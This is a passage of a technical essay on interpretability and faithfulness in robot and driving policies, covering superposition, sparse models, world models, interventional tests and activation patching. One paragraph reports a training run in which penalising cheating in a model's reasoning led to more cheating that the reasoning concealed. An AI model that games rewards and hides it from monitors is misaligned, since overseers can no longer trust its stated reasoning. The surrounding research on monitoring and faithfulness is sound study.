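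The argument's other premises are weaker than they look. By Brooks's own account, the early robots spent most of their computing time on perception and on building models, and relatively little on planning, so the goal wasn't what slowed them down. Müller argues that Brooks's machines contain about as much representation as traditional AI, and that Brooks was rejecting central control rather than representation. Brooks's later robot Toto kept a map and tracked its position on it.

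Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, concedes that a creature can do a lot without concepts. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can let the shapes of the pieces and the gaps determine each move. A robot that collects drink cans could move its hand whenever the picture stops shifting and a streak of red appears. A 1993 text published by Ars Electronica lists a can-collecting robot among the machines researchers had built by such methods. But Kirsh argues that other activities need concepts. Someone who has the concept "red" recognises what red things share and can combine the concept with others, even to describe something that doesn't exist. Taking advice, recalling a similar case and imagining the result of an action all draw on this ability. Using concepts need not be slow, since a speaker chooses among dozens of words in hundreds of milliseconds.

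Household robots have to take advice in this sense. Allen's purposes never changed, so its builders could fix them in the wiring. But a robot that fetches either butter or soup on request must act differently in the same scene, so something inside it has to differ between the two cases. Kirsh's reply therefore shows that a versatile robot needs some internal state that carries its goal, though that state could still be a vector of unlabelled numbers.

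### Variables that nobody can name

1. Good control depends on details that are too many or too subtle for anyone to list.
2. A readable representation contains only what someone has named.
3. A controller that acts on such a representation alone will treat some situations alike when they call for different actions.

Conclusion: the best possible controller must act on something unreadable.

Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov relied on the first premise when he said that nobody could list a sufficient set of variables for driving. The third premise, which describes the approximation error that a strict bottleneck can cause, is also sound. The argument's weak point is its assumption that if nobody has named something, nobody can read it.

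Human skills are a good test because people can do many things they can't describe. Most of us can tie our shoelaces but can't say how we do it. Kirsh points out that few speakers notice themselves putting words together, and that fluent translators often don't notice themselves matching words between languages. Yet any reasonable explanation of what a translator does has to mention concepts and beliefs. Kirsh concludes that introspection is a poor guide to whether someone is using concepts. Translators who can't describe their method may therefore still be using concepts that they can't observe in themselves.

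A skill may even follow a simple rule that the skilled person couldn't state. Suppose that a ball stays in the air for a time $T$ and travels over the ground at speed $v$. Ignoring air resistance, its height after $t$ seconds is $\tfrac12 g\,t\,(T-t)$, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is $v(T-t)$. For a fielder who is already standing at the landing point, the ball's angle above the horizon, α, therefore satisfies

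$$\tan\alpha=\frac{\tfrac12 g\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)}=\frac{g\,t}{2v}$$

so tan α rises at a constant rate. If it rises faster and faster, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if the rise slows down, the ball will fall short. A fielder can thus reach the ball by running so that the rise stays steady, without ever working out where it will land. Researchers disagree about whether fielders use exactly this rule. Still, hardly any fielder could have stated it, and it fits on one line.

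We don't know whether driving or clearing a table has such a compact description. Some skills may have none, in which case no analysis could make the controller understandable to a person. A large number of measurements is a milder problem, because a person can read ten thousand named measurements one at a time, even though nobody could take them all in at once.

The argument also concerns a controller's perception more than its goal. The fielder's goal is easy to state, even though the perception that guides the run is obscure. The walking robot in Nachum and colleagues' experiments likewise did best when its goal was two coordinates. Unnamed variables are therefore a good reason to give the controller a bypass for perceptual detail, but they make the goal unreadable only if the goal has no name either. Some goals do partly lack names, such as the human values that Tesla found hard to codify.

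### Features in overlapping directions

1. There are far more useful features than a network has neurons, and most of them are absent at any given moment.
2. A network can store more features than it has neurons if it lets them overlap, at the price of occasional errors.
3. Each neuron then responds to several unrelated features, so a person can't tell what its activity means.
4. Giving each feature a neuron of its own would leave room for fewer features.

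Conclusion: among networks of the same size, the more readable ones are less capable.

This overlap is called *superposition*. Each feature is a direction in a space whose coordinates are the activities of a group of neurons. With two neurons, a network can give two features directions at right angles, one per neuron, or fit three features in directions 120 degrees apart.

Suppose a robot's network has two neurons and needs to detect a mug, a drawer handle and a human hand. It represents the mug with the direction (1, 0), the handle with (−0.5, 0.87) and the hand with (−0.5, −0.87). When several objects are in view, the network adds their directions. To check for an object, it multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching coordinate of that object's direction and adds the two results. The table shows these sums.

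| In view | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Mug score | Handle score | Hand score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Handle | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Hand | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Mug and handle | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Mug and hand | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Handle and hand | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network counts an object as present whenever its score is above 0.25, it is right in every case except the last, where all three objects are present and their directions cancel out. If each object is in view 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three appear together in one scene in 8,000. A network that reserved one neuron for the mug and one for the handle could never detect the hand, so it would be wrong about one scene in 20.

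With superposition, neither neuron can be interpreted alone. A value of −0.5 on the first neuron could come from a handle or a hand, and a person standing next to the robot would want to know which. However, anyone who finds the three directions can still read the features by calculating the scores exactly as the network does.

### The measured cost of separating features

Researchers have measured how much capability is lost when this mixing is undone, but only in language models, not robot policies. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double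 quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of connected parts that could do the task while the activity of everything else was fixed at its average.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component copies the answer to the end of the string. A different circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over all the preceding text. From reading this circuit, the researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would cause an error. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

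The sparse models were clearer, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If a robot policy needed 100 times as much computation, a latency of 147 milliseconds would become nearly 15 seconds on the same hardware. Some of the extra computation reflects immature engineering, since training left many neurons permanently inactive. But Gao and colleagues expect that computation with scattered connections will always be less efficient than with dense ones.

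For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Larger models did better on both counts. OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* suggests from this that models could be both capable and readable, but Gao and colleagues think their sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. They could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a limit that *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists. By comparison, the robot model π0.7 has nearly five billion parameters.

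Limiting how many neurons are active appears to reduce capability less than limiting how many connections they have. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer language models on short children's stories. Each layer of their main model has 8,192 feed-forward neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal. To score a neuron, another language model wrote a description of what activated it, then used the description to predict whether new examples would. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for guessing. The dense model had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse model needed eight times as many to match its performance.

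Korznikov and colleagues also ran the process in reverse, training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the readable layers, which it did quite accurately. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 readable neurons. One dense neuron mixed signals about body parts, expressions of time and the verbs that follow "they". This is direct evidence for the argument's central premises, because nearly the same computation fitted into an eighth of the neurons and became much harder to read.

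Even sparse models are far from transparent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and asked a language model to write a short program describing where in the text the removal mattered. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if the description held up on new text. In two sparse models, about 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

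The circuits may also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search for small circuits also produced one, with about 30 parts, for a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search can evidently assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't normally do. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training, but the result still leaves some doubt about how much of the 16-fold difference is real.

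A designer might avoid the loss of performance by keeping the dense model as the controller. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps that translate between their internal states. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) pursues a similar aim without training a replacement network. These results are early, but explaining a dense model this way would not change its performance.

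### Two skulls with different internals

If opacity came only from packing features tightly, networks of the same size and ability should be about equally opaque. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a small exception. It studies networks that take a pixel's position as input and give its colour as output, so each network draws a single picture. Users of the website Picbreeder had bred such networks by picking their favourites from 15 images at a time, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. The researchers gave a second network the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to copy the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

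Each neuron's responses across all pixel positions also form a picture, so the researchers could look at the whole computation. In the bred network, the left and right halves match from an early stage, and separate neurons handle the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two halves match only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas changing one in the trained network only distorts the image.

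Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce it. In this example, the disorder can't explain the performance, since an orderly network of the same size performs just as well.

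Unlike superposition, which saves space, this kind of disorder wastes it, because a fractured network stores the same idea several times. It might also make a network generalise worse. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up some pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it had learned to add separately in different contexts. If a robot's policy is opaque for this reason, a tidier policy should cope better with unfamiliar objects.

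The evidence so far is limited. The comparison involves three pictures, and more recent language models rarely make such simple mistakes, though Kumar and colleagues point out that good behaviour doesn't prove the fractures have gone. Picbreeder's users also weren't trying to breed a skull, whereas a robot's designer must choose a target in advance. Gradient descent can train a network to meet such a target, but nobody has shown that a search like Picbreeder's can do so for a difficult task. Orderly networks may therefore exist for many tasks but be much harder to find.

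### What a versatile policy must contain

Brooks held that the world is its own best model, so a robot need not carry one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), however, prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that reliably achieves many different goals must contain a world model. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, it always sees the full state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives its goal as a logical formula, which can describe a chain of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between chains. Its policy is deterministic, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

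Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Under these assumptions, an analyst who has only the policy can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the estimate is off by at most 0.24 if the agent can handle chains of 11 subgoals, and by at most 0.07 if it can handle 101. The analyst gets the estimate by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door sometimes sticks. With its first action, the agent must choose between two goals, that the door opens on at most 30 of its next 100 pushes or that it opens on more than 30. A competent agent chooses the more likely one. By changing the threshold of 30 until the agent switches, the analyst estimates how often the door opens.

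Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has only immediate goals and is optimal at achieving them in the next step, its policy contains no information about these probabilities. The theorem therefore applies to the kind of agent Kirsh had in mind, but not to Allen or the governor, which respond to the present moment and never receive a new goal. In a simulation with 20 states and five actions, the method also recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

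A world model isn't a goal, however. A robot that can fetch either the butter or the soup has the same world model whichever one it is fetching. The analyst in the proof chooses the goals and learns about the world from the agent's responses. Finding an unknown goal is a different problem, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and the analyst would need both the policy and a world model to start with.

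The theorem also doesn't make the model easy to read. Twenty states and five actions already give 2,000 transition probabilities, and a robot with a camera has far more states, most of them only partly visible. Richens and colleagues also stress that the policy encodes the model without necessarily using it to plan. Still, a versatile agent's competence can't depend on having no intelligible structure at all.

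### Cause or coincidence

If opacity causes effectiveness, making a controller readable without changing anything else should make it perform worse. The examples from Brooks and van Gelder do not show this. They show that control can be effective without an explicit goal, but the governor works well even though engineers can already read it.

The argument from unnamed variables shows only that opacity and effectiveness tend to occur together. Both come from the amount of information a controller uses. If someone worked out what every number in a driving network stood for, the car would drive exactly as before. It would drive worse only if a designer removed the numbers nobody could name. The drone races also fit this explanation, since opaque networks both succeeded and failed in them.

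Superposition comes closest to showing that opacity causes effectiveness. When the number of neurons is fixed, separating the features uses up capacity, and the experiments on language models suggest that the loss can be large. But the benefit comes from compactness, and a larger network can have separate features without losing ability. Compactness matters for a robot, which has to compute its next movement on limited hardware before a deadline. This is a reason not to make every neuron readable, but a robot's goal takes up very little of the network. Storing two coordinates or the words "pick up the plate" in a readable form uses almost none of the space that superposition saves.

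## Whether the readable goal drives the robot

Storing a goal as readable text may barely reduce a robot's performance, but people can rely on the text only if the robot acts on it. To test this, an experimenter has to change the text and keep everything else the same. Watching the robot's arm do what the text describes isn't enough, because the policy may have computed the movement from the camera images, with the text only describing it.

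### Replacing the stated goal

In an *interventional test*, the experimenter waits until the policy has written its goal, then overwrites it with another goal that the robot could pursue in the same scene. The images, the instruction and the robot's memory stay the same. Suppose soup and butter are both on the table. If $g$ is the text about the soup and $g'$ the text about the butter, a simple score for the observation $o$ is

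$$E=P(\text{reaches for butter}\mid do(g'),o)-P(\text{reaches for butter}\mid do(g),o)$$

where $do$ means that the experimenter sets the text instead of letting the policy write it. An arm that reaches for the butter in 90% of runs with the butter text and 5% with the soup text scores 0.85. A pure commentary scores zero, however sensible it is, and so would the text that TacitVLA writes for its current step. Experimenters can run the same kind of test on a network's internal activity, but text is easier to replace because anyone can write it.

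The replacement goal must be one the robot can carry out, so "turn right" is a poor test on a road with no right turn. Rewording the original goal without changing its meaning should not change the action. If it does, the policy is probably reacting to unfamiliar phrasing. When the goal does change, the robot should move as the new text describes, since an arm that simply freezes depends on the text but doesn't follow it. People's corrections to Zawalski and colleagues' policy succeeded, which is good evidence that at least some of its text affected the arm.

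Foutter and colleagues use a stricter definition. Their driving policy writes a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a manoeuvre $z_3$, then outputs a trajectory $a$. They call a policy *mechanistically faithful* if overwriting any step $k$ with new text $z'$ gives

$$p(a\mid do(z_k=z'),\,o,\,z_{<k})=\mathbb{E}\big[p(a\mid z_3)\big]$$

where the average is over whatever the policy would go on to write from $z'$ alone. The observation appears on the left but not on the right, so the camera image may influence the trajectory only through the text.

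This condition is hard to train for directly, so Foutter and colleagues train for agreement instead. They count a response as consistent only if all five of these pairs agree: image and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. They prove that, given a perfect judge, every mechanistically faithful policy passes this check. But a policy with a bypass can also pass if one part of the network brakes at a red light while another part writes "stop for the red light".

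### Rewarding agreement between words and actions

Developers often train a driving model to imitate people, then improve it by reinforcement learning. If the model's trajectory depends on the text it writes, better driving should usually come with better text. Foutter and colleagues looked for this pattern in 200 samples from Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of driving models. An annotator compared the text from before and after reinforcement learning, judging whether it had changed and whether each version fitted the scene. Sideways error fell most reliably where the text had improved, but it also fell in cases where neither version fitted the scene and in cases where the earlier version was better.

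If driving improves while the text stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the policy bypasses the text, because it may have become better at carrying out the same correct sentence. The evidence is stronger if the text gets worse as driving improves. However, the 200 samples are split into six categories, which leaves few in each, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

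They then used reinforcement learning to reward agreement directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the five pairs in 40,000 responses, and a smaller model, the critic, learned to reproduce those labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%. They rewarded a driving policy both for accurate trajectories and for responses that the critic classified as consistent. The table compares this policy with others that started from the same network. All were trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 scenarios in Germany.

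| Reward in reinforcement learning | Consistent responses (%) | Displacement error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 27.7 | 6.12 |
| Accurate trajectory | 43.4 | 4.17 |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 57.5 | 4.28 |
| Effect of swapping the reasoning | 43.9 | 4.20 |
| Accurate trajectory and agreement (critic) | 61.4 | 4.32 |

With the critic, consistency was 4 percentage points higher than for the policy rewarded for expert-like reasoning, and 18 points higher than for the one rewarded for trajectories alone. Displacement error was about 4% higher than with trajectory rewards alone in Germany and 3% higher on American roads, although Foutter and colleagues put the increase at roughly 5%. The loss in accuracy is small, but they didn't confirm it in closed-loop driving.

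The gain in consistency is less certain. Gemini supplied the critic's training labels and also judged the final results, so the policy may partly have learned what Gemini accepts, although Gemini did agree with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the pairs, depending on the type. More fundamentally, the study never overwrote the text of the finished policies to see whether they followed the new text. The policy trained on swapped reasoning might have done well on that test, since its reward came closest to the interventional definition, but its consistency score can't show this.

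Rewards that depend on what a model writes can also backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for cheating on tasks accidentally covered a language model's written reasoning as well. The use of terms related to cheating fell by 61% in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

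Foutter and colleagues also tested their policies on rare events by having Gemini add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 driving scenes and judge whether the text and the trajectory responded. In one scene, the policy rewarded only for trajectories wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up, while the policy trained with the critic braked. The critic-trained policy gave matching responses in text and trajectory 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for an Alpamayo model.

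Those percentages amount to five scenes and three scenes. The critic-trained policy's trajectory responded to the hazard in 21 scenes and its text did in 12. Both would have responded in about four of the same scenes by chance, so five is little evidence of a connection. Gemini also counted a scene only if the text gave the hazard as the reason for the manoeuvre, which may have excluded a few. The test also changes the image rather than the text, and a commentary produced from the image would mention the new cyclist whether or not it influenced the trajectory.

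### Correct plans and wrong movements

A robot can also write a correct plan and fail to carry it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a version of π0 that writes a plan, lists what it has done and names the next step. On ten long LIBERO tasks from its training, its plans were always correct, so most failures came from the movements. In one example, the policy wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

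The remedy leaves the policy unchanged and checks its proposed movements before the robot makes them. For each new step of the plan, the policy proposes ten different action sequences. A simulator predicts how each would end, and GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes this comparison.

The check raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% on new combinations of learned skills, such as putting two objects in a basket when the robot had only handled them in separate tasks. When the camera and background changed, the policy with the check succeeded in 45% of attempts, over 17 percentage points more than the next best method. Making the arm follow the plan helped, evidently because the plan was more reliable than the movements.

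With ten proposals, the check takes 347 milliseconds, mostly spent waiting for GPT-4o, and the time grows in proportion to the number of proposals. The robot runs the check once per step of the plan, not for every movement, so the delay may be tolerable for clearing a table but would be far too slow for a racing drone. The method also needs a way to predict outcomes. Wu and colleagues used extra copies of the simulator in which the robot was being tested, so the predictions were nearly perfect. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either would reduce the benefit.

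This remedy makes the text affect the robot's actions, which it may not do through the network alone. If someone changed "soup" to "butter" in the plan, GPT-4o would reject the sequences that end with soup in the gripper. But the check can only choose among the policy's proposals, so if all ten reach for the cream cheese, changing the plan can't redirect the arm.

### How much the action needs the text

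Another way to measure dependence is to stop the policy before it has finished writing. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, did this with Zawalski and colleagues' kind of policy. They made it act after only the first $i$ parts of its text and compared this early action $A_i$ with the action $A$ it chose after writing everything:

$$AF_i=\lVert A_i-A\rVert_1$$

A large distance means the remaining text affected the action. The distance was notably small when the policy wrote no reasoning, so it could often choose nearly the same action without the text. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because the policy started out as OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning.

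They used the measure to check a faster way of writing the plan. On average, only 8.4% of the plan changes from one moment to the next, so their method reuses the previous text and updates all the parts in parallel. On LIBERO, this cut latency from 4,997 to 2,156 ms and raised success from 70.3% to 80.0%. A further version acts on whatever text is available while the updates continue in the background. It cut latency to 686 ms and succeeded in 77.5% of attempts, but its actions generally depended less on the text.

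Cutting the text short is a weaker test than replacing it. In a familiar scene, a policy that follows its text closely might choose the same action without it, so a small distance between the two actions doesn't show that the policy ignores its text. A large distance is ambiguous too. The policy wasn't trained to act on unfinished text, so such text may disrupt its choice of action. The distance also doesn't show whether the later text changed the action in the direction it described.

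Even the instruction a person gives the robot may be unnecessary. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a VLA trained normally with one trained on images alone, without instructions. The table gives their success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, spatial arrangement | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO, objects | 99.6 | 98.8 |
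| LIBERO, long tasks | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO, goals | 9.8 | 97.4 |

In most of these tests, each scene goes with one task, so the robot can infer the task from what it sees. In the goals suite, several tasks share the same arrangement of objects, so a bowl may belong in the drawer or on the stove. There, the policy without instructions scored about what it would get by guessing among the suite's ten tasks.

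If a policy trained without instructions succeeds on a benchmark, the benchmark doesn't require instructions, but a policy trained with them may still use them. The direct test is to swap the instruction and see whether the robot's behavior changes, as Fei and colleagues did with the butter and the soup.

Lian and colleagues explain why policies come to ignore instructions with a limit on information. If $v$ is the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action, then

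$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The left side is how much information the instruction and the action share once the image is known, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, both are zero. If ten instructions are equally likely, the left side can be at most 3.3 bits.

The same reasoning applies to a subgoal that the policy writes itself. If the image and the instruction fully determine the subgoal text, the policy can fit the demonstrations equally well whether or not it uses the text. Training alone then does not guarantee that the action will depend on the text.

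### Making the message necessary

One remedy is to reward actions that reveal the instruction. Lian and colleagues train their policy to increase

$$\log p(\ell\mid a,v)-\log p(\ell\mid v)$$

so that someone who sees the image and the movement could guess the instruction better than someone who sees only the image. This raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, whose simulated scenes look different from the real ones in the training data. It adds no computation at run time. Here, making a policy depend more on a readable goal improved its performance.

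*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) applied a related idea to messages that an agent writes for itself. In a simulated building, four identical ducks stand in separate rooms, each with a made-up tag such as "gavagai" or "plork". The agent earns a reward for touching the duck that its instruction names, then returns to the middle room and receives a new instruction. The tags have only a 10% chance of being reshuffled, so the agent does best if it remembers which duck has which tag.

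A decoder translates the agent's memory $m_t$ into a readable message $z_t$ about what it believes. On its own, the decoder is a probe and has no effect on behaviour. The obvious fix is to feed the message back in along with the next observation $x_{t+1}$:

$$m_{t+1}=f(x_{t+1},z_t,m_t)$$

Roy and colleagues found that this did not measurably change whether the agent acted on altered messages. The memory already contains everything in the message, so the network can ignore the message without losing information.

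*Causal self-talk* removes this redundancy during training by replacing the current memory with an older one from the same episode:

$$\tilde m_{t+1}=f(x_{t+1},z_t,m_{t'}),\qquad t'<t$$

If the agent found the gavagai after time $t'$, its older memory lacks that fact and only the message can supply it. Roy and colleagues describe three ways to train the network to use the message. The agent can continue from the older memory and try to earn reward, learn to reconstruct the memory it would otherwise have had, or learn to reconstruct the choice of actions it would otherwise have made. They report that the resulting agents explain their behaviour faithfully in terms of their beliefs, and that people can control the agents through the messages.

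Such training can affect how well the agent does its task. Roy and colleagues wanted to interfere with the agent as little as possible, but they concede some trade-off because the agent must take the message as input at every step. They argue that designers can in principle limit the effect by restricting which weights the extra training changes, or by adding it to an agent that already works. The reward-based version also needs more experience, because the agent has to act with an outdated memory. Roy and colleagues chose the duck task partly because a good policy is easy to learn, so it is a weak test of how much the method would impair a robot working near the limit of its ability.

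In a VLA, the camera image often makes the text redundant, much as the agent's memory does. A designer might therefore hide or alter parts of the image during training so that the policy has to rely on its text. This would encourage the policy to use the text but would not guarantee that it does, since the full image is available again when the robot is working.

### The cost of closing the bypass

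Guaranteeing that the readable goal drives the robot would require closing the bypass at run time too. In theory, Foutter and colleagues' strict chain does this by letting the trajectory depend only on the stated manoeuvre. Their vocabulary has eight options for speed, such as yielding or following the car ahead, and 12 for steering, which makes 96 possible manoeuvres. The trajectory has 24 points over six seconds, each with two coordinates and a heading.

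The approximation error would be large for a policy that received only the message. A car keeping its lane at a steady 30 km/h and one doing so at 100 km/h could both produce the message "set speed tracking, lane keeping", but over six seconds the first travels 50 metres and the second 167. The policy would have to plan the same trajectory for both, and even one halfway between would be off by about 30 metres on average, compared with 4.3 for the policy trained with the critic. The critic-trained policy avoids this error because its trajectory still depends on the camera image, so it has no guarantee of faithfulness either.

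A richer message would reduce the loss. The designer could add the speed, the curve of the road and the distance to the car ahead, which would make the message close to a planned trajectory. If the steering and braking depend only on that trajectory, it is faithful. The drone races suggest that performance drops a lot when the trajectory is a rigid timetable and only a little when it is a path with some room around it. But a faithful trajectory shows where the car will go, not why, and a written reason beside it might still have no effect on the driving. Even with the bypass closed, a reader may not understand the message, because concept units can carry information that their names don't describe.

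A looser requirement may be enough for most robots. The text has to determine *which* object the arm picks up, but the image can supply the object's position. The normally trained VLA must have worked this way on LIBERO's goals suite. It had full access to the images, yet it succeeded 97.4% of the time on tasks that couldn't be identified from the images alone, about as often as on the suites where the instruction was nearly redundant. The policy's dependence on the instruction came from the training data and didn't noticeably reduce its performance.

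Performance therefore probably drops again if designers insist on a strict guarantee with a short message, but may not if they only want the goal to decide between options that the scene leaves open. None of these studies compared a strict chain with an otherwise identical policy that had an open bypass, so the size of the drop is unknown. The looser approach also gives less assurance in unfamiliar scenes. A policy that has learned to follow "drawer" or "stove" in one kitchen may still rely on the image instead in another kitchen where one task looks much more likely than the rest.

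## Reading goals from policies trained without constraints

Designers can also train a policy only for performance and look for its goal in its internal activity afterwards. This doesn't affect how well the robot performs, so the remaining questions are whether an analyst can find a goal there and whether that goal controls the arm.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A *linear probe* is the simplest tool. In the two-neuron example of superposition, anyone who knew the directions for the mug, the handle and the hand could detect each object with a weighted sum. A probe computes the same kind of sum, but the analyst has to learn the weights from examples. To find out whether a VLA represents butter as its target, the analyst runs it on scenes whose target is known, saves the vector $z$ that one layer produces at each step, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

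$$\phi(z)=w^\top z+b$$

is high when the target is butter and low otherwise. Scenes that took no part in the fitting then show whether the probe works. Each layer of a VLA produces one vector for every patch of the image, every word of the instruction and every part of the coming action, so the analyst also has to choose which of these to read.

A probe can find only what the analyst thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* starts without labels. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activity vector $x$ from a few of them. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used four times as many directions as $x$ has numbers. An encoder computes a strength $\alpha_i\ge 0$ for each direction $u_i$, and a decoder adds the directions up:

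$$\hat x=b+\sum_i\alpha_i u_i,\qquad L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i$$

The first term of the loss $L$ rewards an accurate copy. The second penalizes every direction in use, so most strengths end up at zero. The remaining directions, called *features*, each tend to represent one recurring thing. Ahmed and colleagues then matched the features to a fixed list of concepts, such as "the gripper closes next". They tested each name on episodes they hadn't used to choose it, and kept it only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was strongly active.

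Both tools show what the activity goes along with. To learn what it does, the analyst has to change it. One way is to *clamp* a feature, holding it at a high value while the robot runs. Another is *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run into another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, give a policy the correct instruction in one run and a corrupted one in a second, for example with "left" changed to "right". They then repeat the corrupted run with the activity of layer $\ell$ taken from the correct one:

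$$\text{effect}(\ell)=M(\text{corrupted run, layer }\ell\text{ restored})-M(\text{corrupted run})$$

$M$ is the policy's error in predicting the demonstrated movement. If restoring a layer removes most of the error, that layer carries the information that the corruption destroyed.

Testing each layer this way takes another pass through the network, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Wulff and Cangelosi checked these estimates on two policies. For GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true effects. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.09, which makes the estimates nearly useless for that policy.

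### Replaying one task's activity in another scene

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used patching on whole episodes. They recorded the activity of π0.5's action expert while it completed one task. Then they gave the robot a different scene and instruction, and at every step overwrote the activity in two of the expert's layers with the recording. If the recording held an abstract goal such as "pick up the soup", the robot should look for the soup in the new scene. If it held a particular movement, the arm should reach for the place where the soup was in the original scene.

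The arm reached for the old place. Grant and colleagues report that it reproduced the movement of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and it completed task B in only 2.6%. The 99.6% comes from a comparison of directions. Writing $a_t$ for the robot's action at step $t$ and $a_t^A$ and $a_t^B$ for the actions it takes in ordinary runs of the two tasks, they compute

$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t,a_t^A)-\cos(a_t,a_t^B)$$

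and count how often $\Delta_t$ is positive, leaving out near-ties. As defined, this is a share of time steps rather than episodes, and an action counts if it is merely closer to A's than to B's. Two other VLAs also scored above 96%. GR00T N1.5 scored 57% and SmolVLA 52%, little more than the 50% that would mean no preference.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements tied to positions in the workspace. Some of its behaviour fits this. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, a policy that had learned to put the soup in it dropped the soup outside. But they patched only the last two of the expert's 18 layers. Even a policy with a fully abstract goal would have to turn it into a movement by then, so patching those layers would copy the movement. The experiment therefore shows what the last two layers contain but gives little evidence about the earlier ones.

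Tests on a real robot arm support the same conclusion. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded 76% of the time. They then swapped its activity between two of the tasks.

| Activity in the last layers | Told to move the toy, stacked the blocks | Told to stack the blocks, moved the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Unchanged | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
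| Random, of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

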